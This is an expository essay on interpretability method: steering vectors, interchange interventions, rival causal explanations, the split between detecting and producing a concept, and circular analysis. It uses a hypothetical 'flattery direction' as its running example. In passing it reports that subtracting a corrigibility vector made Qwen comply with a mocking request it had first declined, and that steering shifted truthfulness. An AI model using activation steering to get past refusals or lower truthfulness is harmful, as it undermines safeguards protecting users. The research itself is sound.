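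Natural activations also help in choosing between candidate vectors. If the third activation stays within 0.1 of zero in ordinary conversations, the network never produces anything like v + w, and v is the better candidate. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that contrastive steering is more reliable when the natural differences between examples point in a consistent direction and the two groups separate clearly along it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) finds a similar link between separation and steerability across several model families, after allowing for major confounders. Natural activations therefore help predict which vectors will work, but another vector might work just as well.

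Researchers can also make assumptions about how the network stores concepts. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in unknown concepts. If its assumptions hold, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. It cannot separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data. Venkatesh and Kurapath did not test whether such assumptions would single out a steering vector.

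### Copying a state from another run

In an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on one input, the source, and record a component's state. They then run it on another input, the base, and replace the component's state with the recorded one, so they don't need to invent a new value. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a formal definition. Before making the swap, the researchers predict its result from a higher-level causal model, which is a small set of variables with rules for how they affect one another.

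Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether the shapes are related in the same way as the faces, with both pairs matching or both pairs differing. A simple causal model of the task has one variable for whether the shapes match and another for whether the faces match. It answers "yes" if the two variables have the same value.

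Suppose the base input has matching shapes and different faces, and the source has different shapes and matching faces. The correct answer to both is "no". Researchers take the component that they think records whether the faces match and copy its state from the source run into the base run. According to the causal model, the network should now treat both pairs as matching and answer "yes". If the component merely pushed the network towards the source's answer, the answer would stay "no".

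*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of such swaps in which the network and the causal model give the same output. If the outputs match for every intervention in the comparison, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. The causal model leaves out much of what the network does, but correctly describes how its own variables affect one another and the answer.

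In a causal model of the flattery direction, the chatbot might gush if the user is proud of the work and nobody has told the chatbot to be blunt. Researchers could copy the strength of v from a conversation with a proud poet into one with a user who is indifferent to his own business plan. The chatbot should then gush about the plan, unless its instructions require bluntness. If v only raised the score of "brilliant", the chatbot might still gush about the plan, but it would probably do so even when instructed to be blunt.

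Shih and colleagues ran a demanding test of this kind. They trained language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. They then changed the models' internal record of the part of the state that depended on the order of the moves, but left the written text alone. If the models used this record, they should apply the next move to the altered state. They did so in 80 per cent of cases in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent after random changes of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the models' answers changed accordingly.

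They also copied in a state from a real run that had continued differently. In the first version of the task, the model followed the current move in 80 per cent of cases and the old continuation in 20 per cent. This result is good evidence that the component supplies a state for later computation, because a component that supplied a ready-made answer would have reproduced the old continuation.

Judged by output alone, a function vector did nearly as well, producing the intended next state on 64 per cent of new examples from the same version of the task. But the change it made was more than twice as large, and no more than 13 per cent of that change's squared length lay in the part of the activation space that held the record. Shih and colleagues do not rule out that later layers converted the change into the same record.

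Copying real activations from one run into another can produce a combination that never occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues give a geometrical example, which can be put in numbers. Suppose a network's activations always lie within a circle of radius 5 around zero. The source run has the activations (5, 0) and the base run has (0, 5). Copying only the first activation from the source into the base gives (5, 5), which is outside the circle, about 7.1 from the centre, even though each value occurs naturally.

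### Incompatible explanations that pass the same test

*PLOT* (2026) points out that a causal model can correctly predict the result of every swap researchers have tried and still be wrong about others. Even testing every possible swap may not show which algorithm the network uses, because researchers first have to decide which patterns of activation count as "the faces match". They usually allow only simple translations, such as rotating the activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the translation is not limited in this way. Passing the test would then give no evidence about which algorithm the network used.

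Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, but they deny that each one gives a good explanation. A good explanation should help people predict what the network will do with new inputs, such as arrows in place of faces.

The problem also arises without elaborate translations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list possible explanations and check each one.

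Researchers tested two algorithms as rival accounts of how the network reaches its answer. The first checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if the first check is true and the second false. The other algorithm uses different intermediate steps. It checks separately for "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", and outputs 1 if either is true. Both algorithms passed every interchange test, and there were 159 ways to match one or the other to the network's neurons with perfect accuracy.

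Méloux and colleagues also found no unique explanation when they searched in the other order, starting with circuits, parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. A neuron can have more than one interpretation because we can choose which activations count as "on". Suppose its activation is the sum of the two inputs, so that it can be 0, 1 or 2. If we count anything above 0 as "on", the neuron is on when at least one input is 1, but if we count only 2, it is on when both are.

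Méloux and colleagues found that as a network's hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. They also found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, so rival explanations are not limited to tiny networks with four possible inputs, where there is little to test. Training a network on more logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Language models perform far more tasks than that, which may limit their rival explanations, but nobody can list all the candidates in a large model to check.

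How much this matters depends on what people want from the explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that, on a pragmatic view, several explanations can be acceptable if each lets people predict or control the network. A developer who only wants less flattery from a chatbot can use any explanation that identifies an intervention that works. But someone who says the chatbot flatters because it has registered the user's pride is claiming that a particular intermediate step occurs, and a rival explanation that passes the same tests may not include that step.

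### Recovery while steering continues

A vector's effect can also change in the middle of a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards subjects unrelated to the question. In one run, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while amplifying an SAE feature for body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote, "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, although the researchers were still amplifying the feature. Another language model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

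Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4 per cent of its steered replies and improved on its first attempt in 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models improved in this way in less than 1 per cent of theirs. None of the 7,892 replies without steering contained a restart. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a model that returned to the question without comment.

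Off-topic words alone can trigger a restart, so the model does not need to detect the steering. McKenzie and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B continue the off-topic openings without steering. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent with steering, and about 95 per cent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half with steering. The steering therefore made a good correction less likely.

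It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. The researchers had the steered model continue from three starting points and scored the relevance of each continuation. The scores were 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic opening, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, if it is a stronger cue than an ordinary opening, or from other components counteracting the steering.

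Some evidence suggests that other components are involved. Ablating 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the restart rate from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent. Ablating similarly active features chosen at random did not lower the rate of successful recovery. Restarts are visible in the output, whereas after whole layers are ablated, researchers have observed later layers making up for the loss without any visible correction. Adding a prompt instruction to get back on track after going off-topic had a much larger effect than the ablation, raising the restart rate to 31.7 per cent.

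The ablation and the instruction both changed how often the model corrected itself, although neither altered the steering vectors. E(α) therefore depends on the other components and the prompt as well as on v. It can also depend on how much of the reply the researchers measure. If a chatbot steered towards flattery sometimes corrected itself halfway through a reply, researchers who scored only the opening sentence would report a larger effect than those who scored the whole reply.

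## When detecting a concept and producing it come apart

A name such as "the flattery direction" often implies both that the direction is strong when a text contains flattery and that strengthening it makes the chatbot produce flattery. Researchers with evidence for only one of these claims can easily assume the other.

Simple arithmetic shows why this is risky. Take the contrastive direction v = (2, 1), which is by construction stronger, on average, over the flattering replies used to compute it. The effect of adding v depends on how later layers turn the activations into a praise score. Suppose they take the dot product with a vector w:

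- If w = (1, 0.5), adding v raises the praise score by 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5.
- If w = (1, −2), adding v changes the score by 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0.
- If w = (−1, 1), adding v changes the score by 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1.

For the same activations, v detects flattery equally well in all three cases, because detection does not depend on w. Only an experiment can show which case a real network resembles.

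Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested descriptions of neurons by observing which texts activated the neurons and by intervening on the neurons. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, cite this work as evidence that such descriptions cover some inputs they shouldn't and miss others they should. They also examine how often an SAE feature both responds to a word and makes the model write it.

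### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues gave each feature an input score and an output score. Both scores use the top 20 tokens in the feature's vocabulary projection.

For the input score, they took 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and noted the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the fraction of these tokens that are also on the list of 20. If 40 of 50 peak tokens are on the list, the input score is 0.8.

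For the output score, they ran the model on the words "In my experience," and raised the feature by ten times the activation of the strongest feature at that point. They then looked at whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranked highest as the next word, and calculated

P = (1 − r/V) × p,

where r is that token's rank, p is its probability and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without the amplification. Suppose V is 1,000, and the best of the 20 tokens starts at rank 100 with a probability of 0.001, so P = 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009. If amplification moves a listed token to rank 1 with a probability of 0.6, P becomes 0.999 × 0.6 = 0.5994, and the output score is about 0.6.

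Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, or 6,800 features. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed, and in between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, though the paper gives no percentage. About 60 per cent of features had output scores below 0.01, which means that even very strong amplification hardly moved the model towards any of the 20 words that the projection had listed.

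A feature in layer 8 of the 2B model had an input score of 0.82 for the word "primary" and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if it were continuing from the word "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair". When the researchers amplified it by a suitable amount and gave the model the opening "She saw a", the model wrote about "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

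A feature with a low output score can still affect the network's output. Amplifying the "primary" feature, which had a low score, clearly affected the next word, but that word was "school" rather than "primary". Some features with high scores on both measures behaved similarly. One in layer 18 had "contact" at the top of its list, but amplifying it made the model repeat "lenses", a word further down. Someone who knew only that the feature responds to "contact" would have predicted the wrong word.

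The input score is also a narrow test of detection. A feature that is active on "pitcher" and "inning" and promotes "baseball" detects the topic well, but its input score would be zero if neither "pitcher" nor "inning" were on its list. The split that Arad and colleagues found therefore concerns individual words, and it may be less sharp for topics or for traits such as flattery.

They also tested whether output scores help in choosing features for steering. They steered with each feature on 50 neutral openings and counted how many of that feature's 20 tokens appeared in each short continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The output score and the final count both depend on amplifying the same feature and looking for the same 20 tokens,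 and "In my experience," was one of the 50 openings, so it is unsurprising that features with high output scores did better.

### Separate rankings for detection and steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared methods on detection and steering separately, using the same 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models. For detection, each method scored passages with and without the concept. A method's result is the probability that it scores a random passage with the concept higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

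To score steering, Wu and colleagues had a language model rate each reply from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. They combined the ratings with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
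| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| SAE feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

A linear probe is a direction trained to tell examples with the concept from examples without it. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' method, trains one direction for both detection and steering. These two methods and the contrastive direction were almost equally good at detection, but ReFT-r1 scored more than five times as high as the probe on steering. The supervised steering vector did worst on steering, although it was trained only to make the model write text containing the concept.

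A probe can detect a concept well and still be a poor choice for steering. Suppose a layer has the activations (c + n, n), where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and n is noise unrelated to the concept. The direction (1, −1) is a perfect detector, because (c + n) − n = c. But the concept changes only the first activation, while adding (1, −1) also lowers the second, which may have unrelated effects in later layers. With enough examples, the contrastive direction would be close to (1, 0), which avoids this. Jørgensen and Hansen cite research on brain recordings for the general point that a detector's weights may reflect more than the signal it detects.

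An SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector, which is what the feature contributes to the rebuilt activations. Wu and colleagues used the encoder for detection and the decoder for steering. When they chose the feature that best detected each concept, instead of relying on existing labels, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly.

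Arad and colleagues argued that SAEs had done badly partly because of how Wu and colleagues chose the features. They repeated the steering test on Gemma-2 9B, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, or by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had published. Their filtered scores also leave out concepts whose features fell below the threshold, whereas the published scores for rival methods cover every concept.

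This is better evidence for the output score than the count of listed tokens is, because a separate model judged whether the replies contained the concept. It suggests that many of the labels did not accurately describe what the features produce, and that a quick intervention can identify some of these labels in advance.

Jørgensen and Hansen's reply to AxBench counts against a general split between detection and control. They matched SAE features to Stack Exchange tags, and steering became only modestly worse when they dropped the output-score filter and chose features by detection alone. Even without the filter, the selected features steered better than random ones when the features' existing labels were used for both groups. In this setting, features that detected a concept well also tended to steer well.

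Their features detect the topic of a whole post rather than a particular word, and they kept only the best matches, so the result may not apply to an average feature. They also noticed that some replies on or close to the intended topic received a concept rating of zero, so some of AxBench's apparent steering failures may be grading errors.

### Detectors that work in reverse

A vector that detects a concept well can also push the model's output strongly in the wrong direction. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied this in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*. They built a contrastive vector for each attention head's output for each of five concepts: refusal, truthfulness, wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring short-term rewards) and corrigibility (here, willingness to become less helpful, harmless or honest on request).

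In the main experiment, the models answered multiple-choice questions. Torop and colleagues kept the vectors that scored at least 0.85 on AxBench's detection measure, or 0.8 for truthfulness. They steered with each vector at more than 40 positive and negative strengths, and discarded strengths that spoiled the answers. They then looked for vectors that consistently made the concept less common as the strength increased, with a rank correlation of −0.5 or below between strength and concept score. They took the three vectors with the largest reversed effects for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, and measured them again on separate questions.

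One of the 45 vectors detected wealth-seeking in Qwen with a score of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model's answers less wealth-seeking, with a rank correlation of −1. The researchers also found vectors with reversed effects when the models wrote their own replies. For example, Qwen declined a request to poke fun at people who ask basic arithmetic questions, but agreed when the researchers subtracted a vector that detects corrigibility.

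A thermostat's temperature sensor also works this way. Its reading closely tracks the room's temperature, but holding a match to the sensor turns off the heating and makes the room colder. Similarly, some attention heads may detect a concept and then help hold it back, though Torop and colleagues did not establish that this happens in their models.

Their main experiment does not show how common reversed vectors are, because they selected the most extreme cases. They do not report what share of the good detectors were reversed or what share had little effect. Another experiment gives indirect evidence. Inference-time intervention, an established steering method, takes the heads that best detect a concept and pushes all of them towards it. If some of those heads work in reverse, they will counteract the others.

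Torop and colleagues tried to identify the reversed heads without generating any text. They steered one head and checked, just before the model began its answer, whether later heads that also detect the concept moved towards or away from that concept. This test correctly classified 81 per cent of a set of 45 reversed and 45 regular vectors. They then flipped the steering direction for every head the test classified as reversed. This improved steering in 27 of 30 comparisons, by 0.9 to 138 per cent, and all three exceptions were in Qwen.

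Without steering, 71 per cent of Gemma's answers were truthful. Steering towards truthfulness with the ordinary method left the figure at 71 per cent, while the corrected method, which reverses some of the pushes, raised it to 82 per cent. When the aim was to make Gemma less truthful, the ordinary method produced 75 per cent truthful answers and the corrected method 65 per cent. With only 412 test questions, the rise from 71 to 75 could be chance, but the ordinary method clearly failed to make the model less truthful. Reversed heads therefore seem common enough among the best detectors to interfere with a standard method, though nobody has measured their frequency directly.

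### Predicting where steering works

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to predict whether a contrastive vector will work. He applied a model's unembedding matrix to its activations at each layer, as if that layer were the last, and recorded how often the correct next token ranked first. For each of 24 concepts with two possible answers, he compared the highest accuracy at any layer with the largest steering effect. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

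Ordinary detection was a much worse guide to where steering would work. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained classifier was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. In one demonstration, Billa steered the same model from London towards Paris. Steering at layer 22 made it continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at layer 13 changed nothing.

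His explanation is that steering succeeds when the vector's vocabulary projection favours the intended token. This follows arithmetically for the direct path to the output, so the empirical finding is how well that path predicts the total effect.

The prediction has exceptions. For a concept based on gender, the accuracy was 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes the small increase to the token already having a probability of about 0.4, but that left plenty of room for a larger one. Part of the overall correlation also comes from concepts with an accuracy near zero, which steering barely affects. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models. Billa also found no significant relationship when he compared five more varied kinds of task.

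All these tasks have one-token answers. The method may be less useful for traits like flattery, which can take many forms. In a small Llama model, Billa could steer refusal from the middle layer, where a direction separated the two kinds of example almost perfectly.

### What steering can confirm about a label

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's work on SAE features using Llama 3.1 and public SAEs. They could extract features and steer the model with them, but the results depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context. Features with similar themes were also hard to tell apart.

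Steering might never reveal the kind of mistake in their title. If researchers amplify a feature labelled "coffee" and the model starts writing about espresso, the effect matches the label, but the feature may still be active whenever someone mentions coffins. A café chain that used the feature to count customers' references to coffee would then also count references to coffins. To find the mistake, researchers would have to examine texts that activate the feature, including those that activate it only weakly.

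Steering can support a label that researchers chose by looking at inputs. Ronge and colleagues describe an example from Templeton and colleagues, who asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. It answered "Walk." When they held a feature labelled "transit infrastructure" at five times its maximum activation, the answer became "Walk across the bridge." A label based only on texts that activated the feature would not guarantee this result, because steering it could have had no effect, produced gibberish or made the model less likely to mention bridges.

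If researchers named an unlabelled feature "transit infrastructure" after reading the answer "Walk across the bridge", getting that answer again would show only that the effect is repeatable. They could test the name by checking whether the feature is active in texts about roads and railways.

Researchers named the flattery direction after the effect of adding it, so the corresponding test is whether it is strong when a text contains flattery. It might instead be strong whenever a text is enthusiastic or a user seems upset.

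### Whether a concept word requires both

One objection to this approach is that neither detecting a concept nor producing it is enough to justify naming a component after it. On this view, a component represents flattery only if it carries information about flattery and the network uses that information. Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition of this kind from Freiesleben, which requires that the component be active when the concept appears in the input and that manipulating the component change the concept's role in the model's prediction. In Freiesleben's example, a component represents addition if it is active every time the network adds, and if removing it leaves the network unable to solve addition problems it could solve before.

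If this is right, researchers are wrong to call a direction "flattery" when it only detects flattery or only produces it. Mismatches between detection and control would show that they applied the name before finding anything that represents flattery.

The objection is persuasive about the word "represents". Billa's classifiers could identify the answer from early layers where steering had no effect. Saying that the model represents the answer in those layers suggests that it uses what the classifiers found, but their accuracy is no evidence that it does.

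But using information about a concept is different from producing the concept. The "primary" feature was active on the word "primary", and strengthening it made the model write "school". It therefore seems to meet both of Freiesleben's conditions, even though its output score was almost zero. The reversed vectors may meet them too, since they detect a concept and adding them changes how much of it appears in the answers. The definition requires only a change, so a component could count as a representation of flattery even if strengthening it made the chatbot more blunt.

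A stricter definition could require that strengthening the component increase the flattery. "Strengthening the flattery representation increases flattery" would then be true by definition, but researchers would still need the same two experiments to find out whether any component both detects flattery and increases it.

A simpler label says whether the evidence shows that the vector detects the concept or produces it, for example "active on flattering text" or "increases flattery when added". Knowing one of these is enough for many purposes. A developer could use the vector that detected questions about wealth-seeking with a score of 0.97 to tell when Qwen is being asked about it. But to make Qwen seek wealth less, the developer would have to add that vector, although its name suggests subtracting it.

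## Choosing and testing a label on the same data

Even a modest label such as "increases flattery when added" can be wrong if researchers tested the direction on the prompts they used to choose it. This is evidential circularity, and we can calculate the likely size of the error it causes.

### The best of 1,000 useless directions

Suppose researchers try 1,000 directions, none of which affects flattery. They steer the chatbot with each one on 20 prompts and record how much more exaggerated each reply is than the reply without steering. Because the chatbot picks its words partly at random, these changes vary with a standard deviation of 1. The average of 20 changes then has a standard error of 1/√20, or about 0.224. This is how far the average typically falls from the true value of zero.

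If the researchers had tried only one direction, they would probably have measured an effect close to zero. But they look for the highest of 1,000 averages. If the averages are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest will be about 3.24 standard errors above zero, so the best direction will show an apparent effect of

3.24 / √20 ≈ 0.72.

Someone who analysed this direction as if it were the only one tried would calculate that an effect this large arises by chance about once in 1,700 experiments. But the direction's expected effect on new prompts is zero.

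The error grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of 10 useless directions would show an effect of about 0.34 on average, the best of 100 about 0.56, and the best of 10,000 about 0.86. Using four times as many prompts halves each of these figures.

The researchers can correct for the number of directions they tried by requiring a larger effect. With 1,000 candidates, they would have to require an effect of at least 0.87 to keep the chance of accepting any useless direction to 5 per cent. Or they can test the winning direction again on new prompts. With 80 new prompts, the standard error is about 0.11, so a real effect of 0.72 would be easy to tell from zero. This test takes 80 steered replies, compared with 20,000 for the search.

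A noisy search can also miss a direction that works. If one of the 1,000 directions truly raised the score by 0.5, it would come first only about one time in six, because another direction would usually score higher by chance. A new test would show that the winner was useless, but it would not identify the direction that works.

### Double dipping

Neuroscientists had the same problem with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity in around 100,000 small volumes called voxels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The analysis, which was standard at the time, did not correct for the number of voxels tested, so it found voxels in the salmon that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs.

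In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined a less obvious version of the mistake, which they call double dipping. Researchers select voxels or neurons because of an effect in the data, then use the same data to measure a related effect in the selection. Of 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one such analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. Some of the distortions may have been small or unimportant to the main claim, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that all these papers were wrong.

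They also showed how large the distortion can be. In one experiment, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each one was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team used all the data to select voxels that responded differently in any two conditions, before dividing the data into one half for training a classifier and another for testing it. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the kind of judgement with more than 90 per cent accuracy. It did equally well when the team ran the same analysis on random numbers.

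The team then repeated the analysis, selecting voxels without the test data. Accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the kind of judgement also fell to chance, but accuracy for the kind of object was still about 75 per cent. The original finding about objects was therefore real but exaggerated. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake if they use all their examples to pick a layer or feature and only then set some aside for testing.

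Selection can bias a result even when the selected component is genuine. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by selecting voxels that were more active in A than in D, then compared A with B in the same data. The true difference was zero, but 20 of 100 simulations showed a statistically significant difference, when about five would be expected by chance. Voxels whose measured activity in A was raised by noise were more likely to be selected, which made the region look more active in A than in B. Similarly, researchers who choose a direction because it increases praise for poems may find, in the same data, that it affects poems more than photographs, even if it affects both equally.

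### Functional localisers

When researchers find a component by its function, this raises the question of whether any test of that component is circular. Neuroscientists argued over a version of this question in 2006, about functional localisers, which are short scans that find a brain region by what it responds to. For example, researchers find the fusiform face area in each person by looking for a patch of cortex that responds more to faces than to objects. They then study that patch in further scans.

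Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006) defended locating brain regions by their function in each person in *Divide and conquer*. Regions with the same function lie in slightly different places in different brains, so averaging across brains at a fixed location mixes them with their neighbours. They compare the problem to studying the Gulf Stream, which oceanographers find by measuring water temperature because its path keeps changing. They object to "voxel-sniffing", in which a researcher searches for the voxel that best shows a predicted effect and then presents the effect in that voxel as a result.

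One of their examples shows why using a localiser and then collecting new data is not circular. Epstein and Kanwisher had found an area that responded more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. They used those data to mark out the area in each brain, then ran a new experiment to find out which features of the rooms it responded to. People saw furnished rooms, the same rooms emptied, and the furniture alone in a random arrangement. The area responded as strongly to the empty rooms as to the furnished ones, so the layout of the space seemed enough to explain its response. The way they had defined the area did not guarantee this result, because the area could have responded mainly to the furniture.

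Researchers can study the flattery direction in the same way. They can find it by steering on one set of prompts, then use other prompts to test whether it increases praise only for the user's work or for anybody's. They can also repeat the original test on the new prompts, as Epstein and Kanwisher did when they included furnished rooms again.

Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues (2006) had argued in *A critique of functional localisers* that separate localiser scans can be unnecessary and can give a biased picture of the brain. Friston and Henson (2006) replied to Saxe and colleagues in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer*, where they complained of an "inherent tautology", since researchers who use a localiser study the selectivity of voxels they chose for being selective. They also pointed out that examining one region cannot show that its response is special, because other regions may respond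 in the same way. Non-experts say that the brain processes faces in the fusiform face area, although the standard comparison of faces with objects also finds other regions.

Both sides agreed that researchers should not use the same data to find a region and to confirm the effect that defined it. Friston and Henson wrote that clearly nobody would do this. The two sides disagreed about whether testing for other effects required a separate scan. Friston and Henson preferred to include the localising comparison in the main experiment and test for effects that are statistically independent of it. For example, they noted that the sum of two independent numbers is independent of their difference, so researchers could select voxels by their total response to A and B and then test whether A and B differ.

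Kriegeskorte and colleagues later showed that this can fail if the experiment contains more data for one condition than for the other. Let a and b be the measured responses, with independent errors. The errors in a + b and a − b then have a covariance of

var(a) − var(b),

which is zero only if both measurements are equally noisy. Suppose researchers test each direction on 100 prompts about poems and 10 about business plans, and single changes have a standard deviation of 1. The two averages have variances of 0.01 and 0.1, so the covariance is −0.09. Directions that the researchers select for a high total will tend to have been lucky on the business plans, and will seem to work better on business plans than on poems even if they don't. New data avoid the problem whatever the design.

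The complaint about unexamined regions is easier to answer in a language model than in a brain, because researchers can ablate or amplify any component. But if they test only the flattery direction, they won't know how many other directions have the same effect.

### Localisers in language models

In people, a localiser for language usually compares well-formed sentences with lists of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied one to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) reports that ablating the subset of units it selected significantly impaired the models on linguistic tasks. The localiser selects units by when they are active, which does not guarantee that they affect the models' answers, so a result like this is not circular.

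The damage is hard to interpret without a comparison, since removing almost any part of a network may do some harm. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer* extends the approach to units for reasoning about other people's minds and for mathematical tasks, in 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. It compares ablating the selected units with ablating either random units or the units least active during the task. The least active units are a weak comparison, because setting a unit to zero changes little if it was already close to zero. A stricter comparison uses random units that are as active as the selected ones, as Hoang and colleagues did for pointer-like features.

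*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a similar comparison. Ablating neurons selected for verbs changed the grammatical category in 46.3 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent for random neurons. For nouns, the figures were 22.3 and 4.9 per cent. Differences this large make it unlikely that ablating arbitrary neurons would have had the same effect. However, a comparison with random neurons does not account for luck in the selection. If researchers chose neurons because ablating them caused damage on certain sentences, and then reported the damage on those same sentences, the selected neurons would seem more important than random ones even if all neurons were equally unimportant.

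The name "language network" can also suggest more unity than a localiser establishes. Selecting the 1 per cent of units that respond most to sentences always produces a set of units, whether or not they work together. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for the circuits behind ten tasks in five models. Formal tasks concerned the form of language, such as grammar, and functional tasks concerned its use, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, as one might expect if the models had a separate language network, but circuits for different formal tasks also overlapped little with one another. However, circuits for formal tasks performed other formal tasks better than functional ones, so formal tasks may still share some mechanisms.

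### How the fault arises in interpretability

Researchers often label an SAE feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and then check the label on more texts of the same kind. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features, an unsigned web page, calls this check circular when it uses the same examples that suggested the label. But using different examples may not be enough. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 texts, of which 620 are about coffee and 380 are about coffins, and the 50 that activate it most are all about coffee. A researcher reads 25 of those 50, labels the feature "coffee", and finds that the label fits all of the other 25. The two groups share no texts, but the check missed the coffins because both groups came from the texts with the strongest activation. A random sample of all 1,000 would have included texts about coffins.

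Selecting prompts by their scores can also create a false effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* describes a study that divides neurons by their initial activity and then finds that the quiet ones became more active. Suppose every prompt produces replies with an average exaggeration score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Researchers generate one reply to each prompt and divide the prompts at the median score. By chance, the "sober" half will average about 42 and the "flattering" half about 58. The researchers then steer with a direction that has no effect and generate new replies. Both halves now average 50, so the direction appears to raise flattery by 8 points in the "sober" half and lower it by 8 in the "flattering" half.

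A similar error arises when researchers tune the steering strength on the test prompts. They may try ten strengths, report the best result and describe it as the effect of the direction, although part of it comes from picking the best of ten. If they also choose among 30 layers and five ways of computing the vector, they are picking the best of 1,500 combinations. Neighbouring layers and strengths tend to give similar results, so the error will be smaller than for 1,500 independent combinations, but the best score alone is not enough to work out how much smaller.

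Testing on new prompts does not expose a language model's mistake about a trait if the same model writes the description of the trait, generates the examples and grades the results. Suppose the language model fails to distinguish flattery from politeness. It describes flattery as "warm and appreciative language", and writes polite replies as examples of flattery and curt ones as examples of its absence. The contrastive direction computed from these replies will mostly reflect politeness. Steering with it makes the chatbot more polite, and the language model gives the polite replies high scores for flattery. The scores will also be high on another thousand prompts, because more data averages out random errors but not a mistake that the language model makes on every prompt.

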